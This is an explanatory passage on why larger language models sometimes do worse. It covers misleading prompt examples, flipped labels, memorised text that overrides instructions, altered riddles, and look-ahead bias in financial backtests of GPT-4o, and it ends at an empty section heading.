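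In the tests by McKenzie and colleagues, every series of models started near 50% accuracy and fell below that at about 10²² training FLOPs. Guessing on 315 questions would typically stray from 50% by only about three percentage points, so luck does not explain a large drop. The decline was strong in the DeepMind and Anthropic models. Meta's OPT models and the post-trained GPT-3 models showed some signs of recovery at the largest sizes, and Google's PaLM models, which go up to 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, followed a clear U shape. OpenAI reported that accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% in GPT-4. Size alone may not explain the jump, because McKenzie and colleagues doubt whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models and do not know whether the version tested had been through RLHF.

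Their explanation has three stages. The smallest models can't use either rule, so they answer at random. Larger ones pick up the rule about winning, which takes no arithmetic because the prompt states who won. The most capable ones can also work out the expected value, and they infer from the question's wording that the user wants it.

The first and last stages are plausible, but the middle one has another possible explanation. People often judge decisions by their results, and a model could have learned the habit from their writing rather than from the ten examples. Every prompt in the task contains ten examples that agree, so the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. Including two or three unlucky bets among the examples could help tell them apart. McKenzie and colleagues tried adding more solved examples for Anthropic's base models. Accuracy rose at every size, but the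 larger models still did worse than the smaller ones.

By 2025, leading models no longer failed at the task. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave it to the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, which are trained to write out their working before they answer. Most scored close to 100%, however long they reasoned. The prize questions have been public for years, so some of these models may have been trained on them.

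The other prize task of this kind, Repetitive Algebra, gives nine simple equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a question whose answer is again 39. A model can get full marks without doing any algebra by copying the most common answer, but it gets none if it copies the most recent one. Performance fell with size in GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models, which suggests that the larger ones copied the most recent answer more. This decline may mean only that they switched from copying the most common answer, which happened to be correct, to copying the most recent one. Performance rose with size in PaLM, mostly rose or followed a U shape in OPT and the post-trained GPT-3 models, and was nearly perfect in GPT-4.

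### A theory of why larger models notice more noise

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a mathematical reason why larger models might be easier to mislead. They argue that small models use only the most important features of the examples, while larger ones use more features and so let in more noise.

They prove this for two highly simplified models. In the first case, each example in the prompt is a list of numbers with an answer that is a weighted sum of them, and the model has to infer the weights. The model is one layer of simplified attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of a prompt. Its size is r, the number of independent directions (combinations of the input numbers) that it can use. After training on prompts with noise-free answers, the best model of size r uses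 the r directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. If the training prompts were long, its expected squared error on a new prompt with M examples is about

R + [(r + 1)S + rR + rσ²] / M

S is the variance of the signal in the directions that the model uses, R is the signal's variance in the directions it doesn't use, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the examples' answers. A larger model leaves out less of the signal, which lowers R, but it also has a larger r, which multiplies everything in the brackets.

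Suppose the signal and the noise each have a variance of 1. A model that ignored the examples and always answered 0 would then have an error of 1. The formula gives the following errors for a small model with two directions and a larger one with eight.

| Examples in the prompt | Where the signal is | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | all in the first two directions | 0.31 | 1.06 |
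| 16 | half in the other six | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| 160 | all in the first two directions | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 160 | half in the other six | 0.53 | 0.11 |

With 16 examples, the larger model would do better if it ignored them. When half of the signal lies in the other six directions, the larger model overtakes the small one at 25 examples. When all of the signal lies in the first two directions, the larger model never catches up, though the gap shrinks as examples are added. The regression with too many features has the same trade-off, but it uses 120 months of data rather than a few lines of a prompt.

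In the second case, the label depends on whether two hidden features match, and size means the number of attention heads, each of which applies its own pattern of attention. Under certain conditions, the heads of the best small model are a subset of those of the best larger one. If two of eight features are important and the question concerns those two, models with four and eight heads both pick up the signal, but the one with four picks up half as much noise.

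These results depend on a mismatch between training and use. The larger model could match the smaller one exactly by giving its extra directions no weight, but it learned to use them because its training answers contained no noise and depended on every direction. The table's prompts are short and noisy, and some directions may not matter in them. Real language models train on text full of short lists and mistakes, so they could learn to fit such prompts more cautiously. The simplified attention also learns poorly from examples. With 16 noise-free examples, the larger model in the table would still have an error of 0.56, whereas ordinary least squares would recover all eight weights exactly.

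Shi and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models by adding an irrelevant sentence to sentences from film reviews. In 100 prompts, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 attended mostly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter version also attended to the irrelevant sentence. This fits the theory, but the test compared only two models, and attention to a sentence does not show that the sentence changed the answer.

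### Flipped labels

Their main evidence comes from an experiment that Wei and colleagues designed. A prompt shows sentences labelled as positive or negative, with some or all of the labels swapped, and the model then labels a new sentence. The marking still uses the correct labels, so a model that perfectly followed fully swapped examples would score 0%.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of swapped labels on six classification tasks, with 16 examples per class. The accuracy of small models fell only a little and often stayed above 50% even when every label was wrong. Large models followed the examples, and the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with fully swapped ones. Reversing all its answers would have given 9.7%, so its accuracy fell about 84% of the way to a full reversal. However, no base GPT-3 model, even the largest, fell significantly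 below chance. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in base and post-trained Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, using 16 examples per prompt.

The two papers interpret similar curves in opposite ways. Shi and colleagues take them to show that larger models are less robust to noise, while Wei and colleagues take them to show that larger models have gained the ability to override what they learned in training when the prompt contradicts it. Which interpretation is right depends on how many labels are swapped. If all 16 are swapped, the user has most likely adopted a reversed convention, and it is sensible for the model to follow it. If half are swapped, the labels carry no information and the model should fall back on what it knows. If only four are swapped, the examples still favour the normal convention, by odds of 3⁸ to 1, or about 6,600 to 1, for a reader who assumes that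 one label in four is wrong. A large fall in accuracy with four swapped labels would therefore be a failure to cope with noise, whereas a fall with all 16 swapped shows that the model has learned the pattern.

The theory also fails to explain why small models keep their answers and large ones switch when every label in the examples is swapped. In its first case, the prediction is proportional to the answers in the examples, so reversing every answer reverses every prediction, whatever the model's size. In the second, the best model's heads come in opposite pairs, so reversing every label changes nothing, again at any size. The theory leaves out the meaning of the labels. A real model has already learned what "positive" means before it is given the prompt, and small models seem to rely on that knowledge. The theory may still explain why scattered errors do more harm to larger models.

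A further experiment supports the view that larger models learn more from examples. Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar", so that a model could succeed only by learning from the examples. Accuracy dropped much more in small models than in large ones, and adding more examples helped the large models more. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters performed at chance, while the one with 540 billion performed well above it. The PaLM models share their training data and method, so the difference is probably due to the number of parameters.

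Instruction tuning makes models less likely to follow swapped labels. With every label swapped, the accuracy of base PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions never went below chance. Instruction tuning also made the models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so it strengthened their ability to learn from examples, but it strengthened their reliance on the meaning of labels more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) confirms that instruction-tuned models fail to follow swapped labels. It proposes further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, which forces a model to learn from the examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tests small models on swapped sentiment labels and on a three-way task in which each label takes the next one's place, and concludes that they cannot flip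 their labels.

These results fit the proposed cause of Hindsight Neglect, because a model that learns more from its examples will also learn more from a chance pattern in them. They fit less well with another idea from McKenzie and colleagues, that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and so give less weight to the prompt. Both ideas can be true if the outcome depends on how strong the evidence in the prompt is compared with what the model learned in training. Sixteen or more examples that all support the same pattern are stronger evidence than a single instruction.

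### Longer reasoning and student grades

A model can also use more computation without being larger, by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Gema and colleagues tested whether this makes it more likely to rely on irrelevant information. In their main test on noisy data, a model predicts a student's grade, from 0 to 10, using the student's stress level, gender, and daily hours of study, sleep, exercise and social life. Study time has a correlation of 0.73 with the grade, so it accounts for about 53% of the variance. Several other features have little or no correlation with the grade.

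The researchers used 500 students and nine models, and measured the root-mean-square error, which is roughly how many grade points a typical prediction missed by. In one set-up, the prompt specified a number of reasoning tokens and instructed the model to use them all. In another, the model reasoned with no set length, and they compared the shortest and longest of its five answers to each question.

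When the prompt required long reasoning and included no examples, error rose clearly in Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, rose less consistently in DeepSeek R1, and fell in Qwen3-32B. The changes in Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, o3 and QwQ-32B were too noisy to meet the paper's criterion of a change of more than 0.05 with non-overlapping confidence intervals. When the models chose how long to reason, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse. Much of the harm therefore came from forcing the models to reason for longer. A milder prompt, which let them use less than the whole reasoning allowance, reduced the harm in Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

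Without reasoning, Opus 4's predictions followed study time fairly closely. As its reasoning grew longer, they depended less on study time and more on sleep, stress and physical activity. One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4, exercised for 9 and had a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a short reasoning allowance and 5 with a long one. Its longer reasoning gave a plausible explanation, that so much exercise must be exhausting, but hours of exercise are a poor predictor of grades. In each of the complete records that the paper prints, the five activities add up to exactly 24 hours, so the nine hours of exercise may just be the time left over in the day.

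Adding 8 or 16 other students and their grades to the prompt lowered every model's error, and longer reasoning no longer increased it, except in o3-mini. Opus 4 went back to relying on study time. In its written reasoning, it looked for the most similar students among the examples and kept its predictions close to their grades.

Something similar happened in a simpler test, where the model has to count two objects in a prompt that also mentions irrelevant probabilities. One prompt lists a board game and a video game, then adds a 13% chance that they are imported and a friend's view that the number of games is probably even. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 answered 2. When allowed to reason at length, it considered 2 several times but kept returning to the percentages, and finally answered 26, which is 13 times 2. Across the test, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as its reasoning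 got longer. OpenAI's o3 stayed almost perfect when told how much to reason, but its reasoning was also shorter.

Examples helped the models predict grades because the researchers drew the examples at random from the same group of students. In a further test, they rearranged the data so that more study time went with higher grades overall but lower grades within each subgroup. The models' error was between 0.2 and 0.25 when the examples came from the same subgroup as the question, between 0.5 and 0.65 when they came from a mixture of subgroups, and between 1.2 and 1.5 when they came from a different subgroup. The error stayed about the same whether the models reasoned for 100 tokens or 20,000, because they could not work out from the prompt that examples came from other subgroups.

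## Memorised text that displaces the right answer

A model that learns too readily from its examples can pick up a chance pattern in them. A model can also make the opposite mistake and recite memorised text instead of following the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this second mistake to a strong prior. It could produce inverse scaling because larger models memorise more of their training text.

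### How much text a model stores

Memorisation means storing particular training passages or facts so that the model can reproduce them. Researchers usually test for it by prompting the model with the start of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token passage in the training data, and the model, given that passage and picking the most likely token at every step, reproduces the string exactly. Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

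"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Given the start of a passage from the Pile, a model passed if it reproduced the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points, a trend that held almost exactly across the four model sizes. Better guessing explains little of this increase. A GPT-2 model similar in size to the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, but trained on other text, completed about 6% of the passages, compared with GPT-Neo's 40%. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were easy to guess, such as number sequences and common phrases.

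The 19 points come from a sample that the researchers weighted towards heavily repeated passages. The largest model is 48 times the size of the smallest, so on this sample the fitted line puts them about 32 points apart. When they drew passages evenly from the Pile, the largest model completed 7% of 1,000-token passages and the smallest 4%, a gap of only three points.

Repetition and prompt length matter as much as model size. The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in the training data, and the rate rose steadily with the number of copies. On the weighted sample, the largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. In another set of models, removing duplicates from the training data cut the rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. It did not help for passages with more than about 100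 copies, possibly because the method missed near-duplicates.

Size predicts memorisation well only among models with the same training data. Meta's OPT models also memorised more as they grew, but the one with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Its developers had removed duplicates from the training data and changed the mix of sources, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which change was responsible. The Pythia models allow the cleanest comparison because they range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the larger ones memorised more sentences.

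A model may reproduce a passage it has not memorised. For example, a model that can do arithmetic might give the value of 2¹⁰⁰ without ever having seen it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore measure memorisation by compression. A passage to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode using that model. Their measure of how much the model has memorised about the passage is the number of bits this saves compared with an encoding that uses only general knowledge of such text.

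Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings to rule out general knowledge altogether. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no rule could shorten it. As they added strings, the total the models stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 10 million parameters could hold about 51,000 of the strings in full. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the figure depends on the set-up.

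Even 3.6 bits per parameter is very little compared with a modern training set. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If the estimate holds at that size, which is far beyond the 20 million parameters they tested it on, the model could store about one five-hundredth of a bit per token, enough to reproduce only a tiny part of its training text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large amounts of real text without duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Models are more likely to memorise famous sayings and popular riddles because so many pages repeat them.

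### Why recitation can win

Suppose a model has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" and is choosing between "fonder" and "heavy". Going by its training text alone, it puts the odds at 999 to 1 in favour of "fonder". The prompt, however, tells it to end the saying with "heavy". Suppose the model considers that instruction a hundred times as likely to come before "heavy" as before "fonder". The odds are then

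999 / 100 = 9.99 to 1

in favour of "fonder", which gives it a probability of 91%. The model has taken the instruction into account, and the odds fell a hundredfold as a result. They started too high for that to be enough.

Both numbers can grow with model size, because a larger model may have memorised the saying more strongly and may also interpret the instruction more accurately. The invented figures below show how accuracy could fall and then recover.

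| Model | Prior odds for "fonder" | Odds from the instruction for "heavy" | Probability of "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 60% |
| Medium | 999 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 9% |
| Large | 9,999 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 | 91% |

The medium model does worst because its recall of memorised text has improved more than its ability to follow instructions. Whether performance recovers in a real series of models depends on which ability improves faster, and the arithmetic does not guarantee that instruction-following will catch up.

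Flipped labels may succeed where an instruction fails because there are more of them. If each of 16 examples counted as separate evidence and tripled the odds, together they would multiply the odds by about 43 million.

A strong prior is also usually correct, since "Absence makes the heart grow" nearly always continues with "fonder" on an ordinary web page. But it can cause errors when a user asks for a rare continuation.

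### Memo Trap, Resisting Correction and Redefine

Memo Trap consists of 936 prompts like the one about absence. In most series of models, larger models did steadily worse. OPT and PaLM improved slightly at the largest sizes, but both started above chance and ended below it. Two versions of GPT-4, one with RLHF and one without, also scored below chance, and the one without RLHF did worse than every GPT-3 model. Because the decline looked similar in every series, McKenzie and colleagues conclude that it does not depend on the details of a company's training data or method.

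They acknowledge that the task could misjudge a model that picks the familiar word, because the word might begin a longer ending that follows the instruction, such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy". They suggest ruling this out by putting a full stop after each option, although the example they print already has one. Some of the prompts go beyond proverbs, and there recitation can lead a model to reproduce racist laws when told to write a positive statement.

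In the Resisting Correction task, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included. One sentence reads "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions", and the model must choose between "prios" and "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones corrected it more often. PaLM, OPT, Gopher and Chinchilla showed signs of recovery at larger sizes, but only in the Chinchilla series did the largest model beat the smallest.

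A model can fail this task without having memorised that particular sentence, because a general expectation that people spell words correctly is enough. The task therefore tests the strength of a learned prior more than the recall of stored text. Correcting "prios" would be right in a noisy text, where nearly every such word is a typing error, but here the instruction is to repeat the input, so the model should reproduce the error.

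Post-training made the decline steeper in Anthropic's RLHF models and in GPT-3 models trained on highly rated outputs. This is surprising because both kinds of training are supposed to make models follow instructions. One possible reason, which the contest did not test, is that people who rate a model's replies prefer those without spelling mistakes.

The Redefine task changes the meaning of a familiar symbol or word. One prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The answer is now 4, but a model that uses the usual value will choose 3. The results were noisy, but in every model series the largest model did worse than the smallest. All the smallest models scored above chance, while in more than half of the series, including Chinchilla and PaLM, the largest scored at or below chance.

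A small model may get these questions right without understanding the instructions. It can choose "4" because the prompt contains "462", or "prios" because that word appeared a line earlier. Part of the decline might then come from larger models doing less of this simple copying. The cause of the Redefine result is also uncertain. The organisers first presented it in *Inverse Scaling Prize* as an easier task hidden inside a harder one, then moved it to the strong-prior group in their later paper.

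### Altered riddles

Newer tests change a well-known puzzle just enough to change its answer. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 such puzzles and made each trivial with a small edit. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, though proving this takes some thought. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, matching the yellow ones, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all the chameleons end up maroon.

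All ten models did worse on the altered puzzles, which were easier, than on the originals. GPT-4o solved 75% of the originals and 20% of the altered puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% and 63%, and OpenAI's o3 solved 88% and 74%. One of the two strongest models on the originals still had a large gap between its scores. The weakness has therefore persisted across several generations of models, but it is not inverse scaling, because newer models generally did better on the altered puzzles too.

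To check that memory was responsible, the researchers reworded 64 of the altered puzzles so that they no longer resembled the originals. The chameleons, for example, became supporters of three football clubs. Every model tested did better on the reworded versions, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The models could therefore follow the logic of many puzzles they had got wrong in the familiar wording.

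The written solutions also suggest recitation. On 22 of the 97 altered puzzles, OpenAI's o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to that of the original puzzle. It answered the chameleon question correctly, but its argument was adapted from the original proof and did not use the simpler fact that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. Counting correct answers can therefore miss some recitation. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same behaviour on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles.

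In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) measured memory and accuracy on the same riddles. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, simply because a night has passed. Nine models answered every riddle ten times with extended reasoning switched off. To measure recall, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and counted how often it produced the rest almost word for word.

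| Model | Riddles recalled | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |

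The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. About nine in ten of their mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. The three models that recalled the fewest riddles scored lowest on the originals, but on the altered riddles they beat every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same pattern held for individual riddles. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower.

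Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered ones, so a model that has memorised a riddle does not always repeat the memorised answer when the riddle changes. The comparison shows little about the effect of model size, because most of these companies do not publish parameter counts. Qwen's model has several times as many parameters as Llama's and did about equally well.

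Fascendini and colleagues gave the same riddles to 100 people, who scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. This confirms that most people can answer the altered riddles. It is weaker evidence that people are better at setting a memorised answer aside, because few participants seem to have known the riddles. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, and these made up only 8 of 600.

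The paper also considers the objection that models are reasonable to expect a trick, since nearly every text that looks like a riddle is one. It replies that the models still failed to check whether the question contained a trick. Both points have some merit. A user who types a famous riddle with one word changed may have misremembered it, so the original answer could be more helpful. This defence is weaker for the question about the cowboy who leaves on Monday, because that question makes complete sense as written.

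### A Monty Hall problem where staying is right

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant tries to pick the one door out of three that hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers to let the contestant switch. The first choice is right one time in three, so switching wins two times in three, an answer that is famous because most people find it hard to believe.

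*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) includes a version of the Monty Hall problem that reverses the usual answer. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, which is worth a fortune. The host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, he opens one of the other two that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

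Before the host acts, the chosen door is equally likely to hide the valuable sheep, the ordinary sheep or the car. If it hides the valuable sheep, he always reveals the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he reveals the ordinary one only half the time. It can't hide the ordinary sheep, which he has revealed. The chosen door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car, and staying wins two times in three. Several of the models tested nevertheless answered "switch".

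The reversed problem was one of 20 counterintuitive ones that Avena and colleagues gave to eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 59%, compared with 96% on 50 ordinary textbook exercises. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best, at 84%. The researchers also compared famous paradoxes with disguised versions that kept the same probabilities, and accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. Most of that fall came from losing the help of memory, since a model that doesn't recognise a problem has to work it out. Recognition does harm only in a case like the reversed Monty Hall problem. Some of the stronger models also named the original problem despite the disguise.

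The same models could also rely too much on the prompt. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to the prompt, along with another model's reasoning, accuracy fell by an average of 34% relative to its earlier level. A general preference for memory over the prompt cannot explain both results.

### Reading times

These tasks have a clear right answer, and memorised text interferes with producing it. Memorisation may also interfere with predicting how long people take to read each word of a text, which is a noisy measure. Readers tend to slow down at words they don't expect, but their times also vary with attention, tiredness and many other factors. Psychologists estimate how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a language model gives the word in its context. They then test how well surprisal predicts the recorded times.

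Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, found that larger GPT-Neo and OPT models were better at predicting text but worse at predicting human reading times. The larger models particularly underestimated how long people spend on names.

Oh and Schuler suspect that larger models predict human reading times less well because they have memorised more text than readers have. Suppose an article mentions a little-known minister. A reader who gives the surname a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits and pauses over it. A large model whose training data contained the name many times might give it a probability of one in two. That is a surprisal of 1 bit, which wrongly implies that the reader will move straight on.

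Later work makes memorised passages a less certain explanation. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) found that the decline with size was strongest for the rarest words, which larger models predict too accurately to resemble human readers. Part of the larger models' advantage in predicting these words came from using more of the preceding text, which doesn't require reciting memorised passages. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) took word probabilities from the middle layers instead of the final one. With those, larger models predicted human reading at least as well as smaller ones. A large model can therefore contain a good estimate of what a reader expects even if its final output doesn't.

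### Facts that only memory can supply

Some questions have no pattern to learn. A stranger's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model that hasn't stored the date will be right about once in 365 tries, however well it reasons. A larger model has an advantage on such questions because it can store more facts.

Specifying a birthday takes about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365). A million birthdays take 8.5 million bits, which would fill about 2.4 million parameters at 3.6 bits each, or nearly 11 million at 0.8. These are minimum figures, since the model also needs parameters to recognise the names and interpret the question. Morris and colleagues note that earlier studies found that the number of facts a model can store is roughly proportional to its size.

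Memorising birthdays is useful because they don't change. Past flips of the 60% coin help predict new ones only by showing the share of heads. A model that had memorised those flips could still appear to forecast very well if someone tested it on them, and the same can happen with share prices and news events. A passage can also be repeated often and still be false, so a model can memorise a popular mistake as easily as a birthday.

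## Remembered outcomes mistaken for forecasts

Look-ahead bias is the error of testing a forecaster on events whose outcomes it already knows. It is common with language models because waiting for new data takes years, so researchers often run a backtest instead. They pick a past date, give the model information from before that date and ask it what happened next. If the model's training text runs to late 2023, that text probably includes many accounts of how share prices moved in 2020. A model that repeats those accounts scores as well as one that works out the answer.

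Keeping later information out of the prompt doesn't prevent look-ahead bias, because the model's parameters already contain that information. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text from before the 2008 crisis might classify the article as optimistic, while one trained on text about the crisis might classify it as negative. The bias can therefore affect tasks that don't look like forecasting, such as judging a text's tone or listing the risks it mentions. Extracting a company's name is usually unaffected, because the answer doesn't depend on later events.

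Larger models trained on the same text memorise more of it, so memorisation can inflate their backtest scores more. In the invented example below, two models predict whether a share price rose or fell. Each is always right about outcomes it recalls, and its accuracy on the rest reflects its forecasting skill.

| Model | Outcomes recalled | Accuracy without recall | Accuracy on past events | Accuracy on future events |
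|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 52% | 56.8% | 52% |
| Larger | 60% | 54% | 81.6% | 54% |

When the test switches from past events to future ones, the larger model loses 27.6 percentage points and the small one only 4.8, but the larger one is still the better forecaster. A steep fall after a model's cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, suggests that the backtest overstated its skill. The fall is inverse scaling only if the larger model also ends up below the smaller one. That could happen if memorisation distorts the larger model's forecasts, for example if its training text mentions a company's past success so often that recent bad news has no effect on them. Look-ahead bias can also mislead people who choose a model by its backtest. If the larger model's real skill were only 50%, it would still score 80% on past events and look much better than the small one.

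### What GPT-4o recalled

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, for economic and financial figures on particular dates from 1990 to early 2025. They also showed it front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal and asked when each had appeared.

| Test | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on the daily close of the S&P 500 share index | 0.6% | 16.9% |
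| Correct direction of the index's daily move | 81% | 46% |
| Average error on the US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Correct month and year of the headlines | 90% | 21% |

Recall was better for recent years and well-known companies. For month-end share prices between 2014 and 2023, the average error was about 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest.

Some measures of error would have hidden the difference. When the prompt included the index's previous two closing values, the average error was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. The index usually moves little in a day, so repeating the last value also gives a small error, and the low error after the cutoff doesn't show that the model could forecast. The gap was still clear in the direction of the move, which the model got right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it.

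A model may also fail to use what it remembers. In a further test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to "forecast" the index instead of asking for its value. For dates before its training cutoff, it got the direction right 74% of the time without recent prices in the prompt, but only 49% of the time, no better than chance, when they were included. A recall test can therefore show that a backtest is at risk, but not how much of the result came from memory. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) addresses this with a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent predictive power depends on memorisation.

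The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 recalled the main US share indices less accurately than GPT-4o, with average errors of 2% to 4.5% compared with 0.5% to 1.8%. Size is one possible reason, but the study doesn't isolate its effect, because the two models come from different companies and had different training data.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only information from before a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o a false cutoff of December 2010 and asking for quarterly US economic growth. They checked whether each answer was on the correct side of 2.5%. GPT-4o was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the false cutoff seemed to have no effect.

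That result comes from the weakest version of the test. The system prompt, which holds a developer's background instructions, stated a knowledge cutoff of 2010 but did not ask the model to ignore anything. When the user's message also told GPT-4o to restrict itself to the period up to that cutoff, it declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the rest. The paper contrasts the 98% with an accuracy of 40% after the real cutoff, but that figure covers only six quarters.

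A larger test on the S&P 500 gives better evidence that instructions to ignore later knowledge fail. The user's message told GPT-4o to use no knowledge from after the previous day. For dates before its real cutoff, this raised its average error only from 0.61% to 0.81%, and it still got the direction right 70% of the time. *ExAnte* (2025) reports similar leaks in other models on questions such as Apple's share price a year after 30 December 2021.

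When a model is told to ignore what it learned about events after a certain date, even a refusal or a wrong answer is hard to interpret. The model may have set that knowledge aside, or it may be using it to imitate someone who lacks it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, such answers can't be used to work out what the same model would have predicted if its training had stopped at that date. The same problem arises if developers train a model to forget later events and then check only its answers.

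### Hiding names and dates

Researchers can also mask a text by removing names, dates and numbers, so that the model can't recall the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements of company earnings calls this way, but GPT-4o still worked out that one was from a call by Ethan Allen, an American furniture maker, in the first quarter of 2018. It identified 66% of the calls by large companies and 31% of those by small ones.

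Masking worked better on short texts. When GPT-4o saw a single masked headline about one of the largest companies, it named the company 7.5% of the time. The researchers compare this with 1.4% for a random guess, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%. Recognising a company doesn't prove that the model remembers what happened to it. When GPT-4o saw a month's masked headlines, it named the company in 21% of cases from before its training cutoff and 29% of cases from after it, whose outcomes it could not have known.

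Stronger masking also removes information that a forecaster needs. A report that a smartphone maker faced weak Chinese demand in late 2018 clearly points to Apple. Changing it to "A company reported weak demand" hides the company's identity but leaves the model little information to forecast from. Yet masking can improve a backtest, according to earlier work by Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin that Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite. This may be because a familiar company name distracts the model from the news.

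*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) proposes FinCAD, a method that tries to remove the influence of memory as the model produces its answer. It uses a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers and steers the answer away from it. The corrections were larger for 2010–2020 than for 2025, which is after the models' cutoffs, and one model, Phi-4-14B, had none in 2025. This is expected if the method targets memory. But *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that FinCAD uses data from after the cutoff to set its scale, and that its developers did not test a version fixed in advance.

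### Models whose training stops at a date

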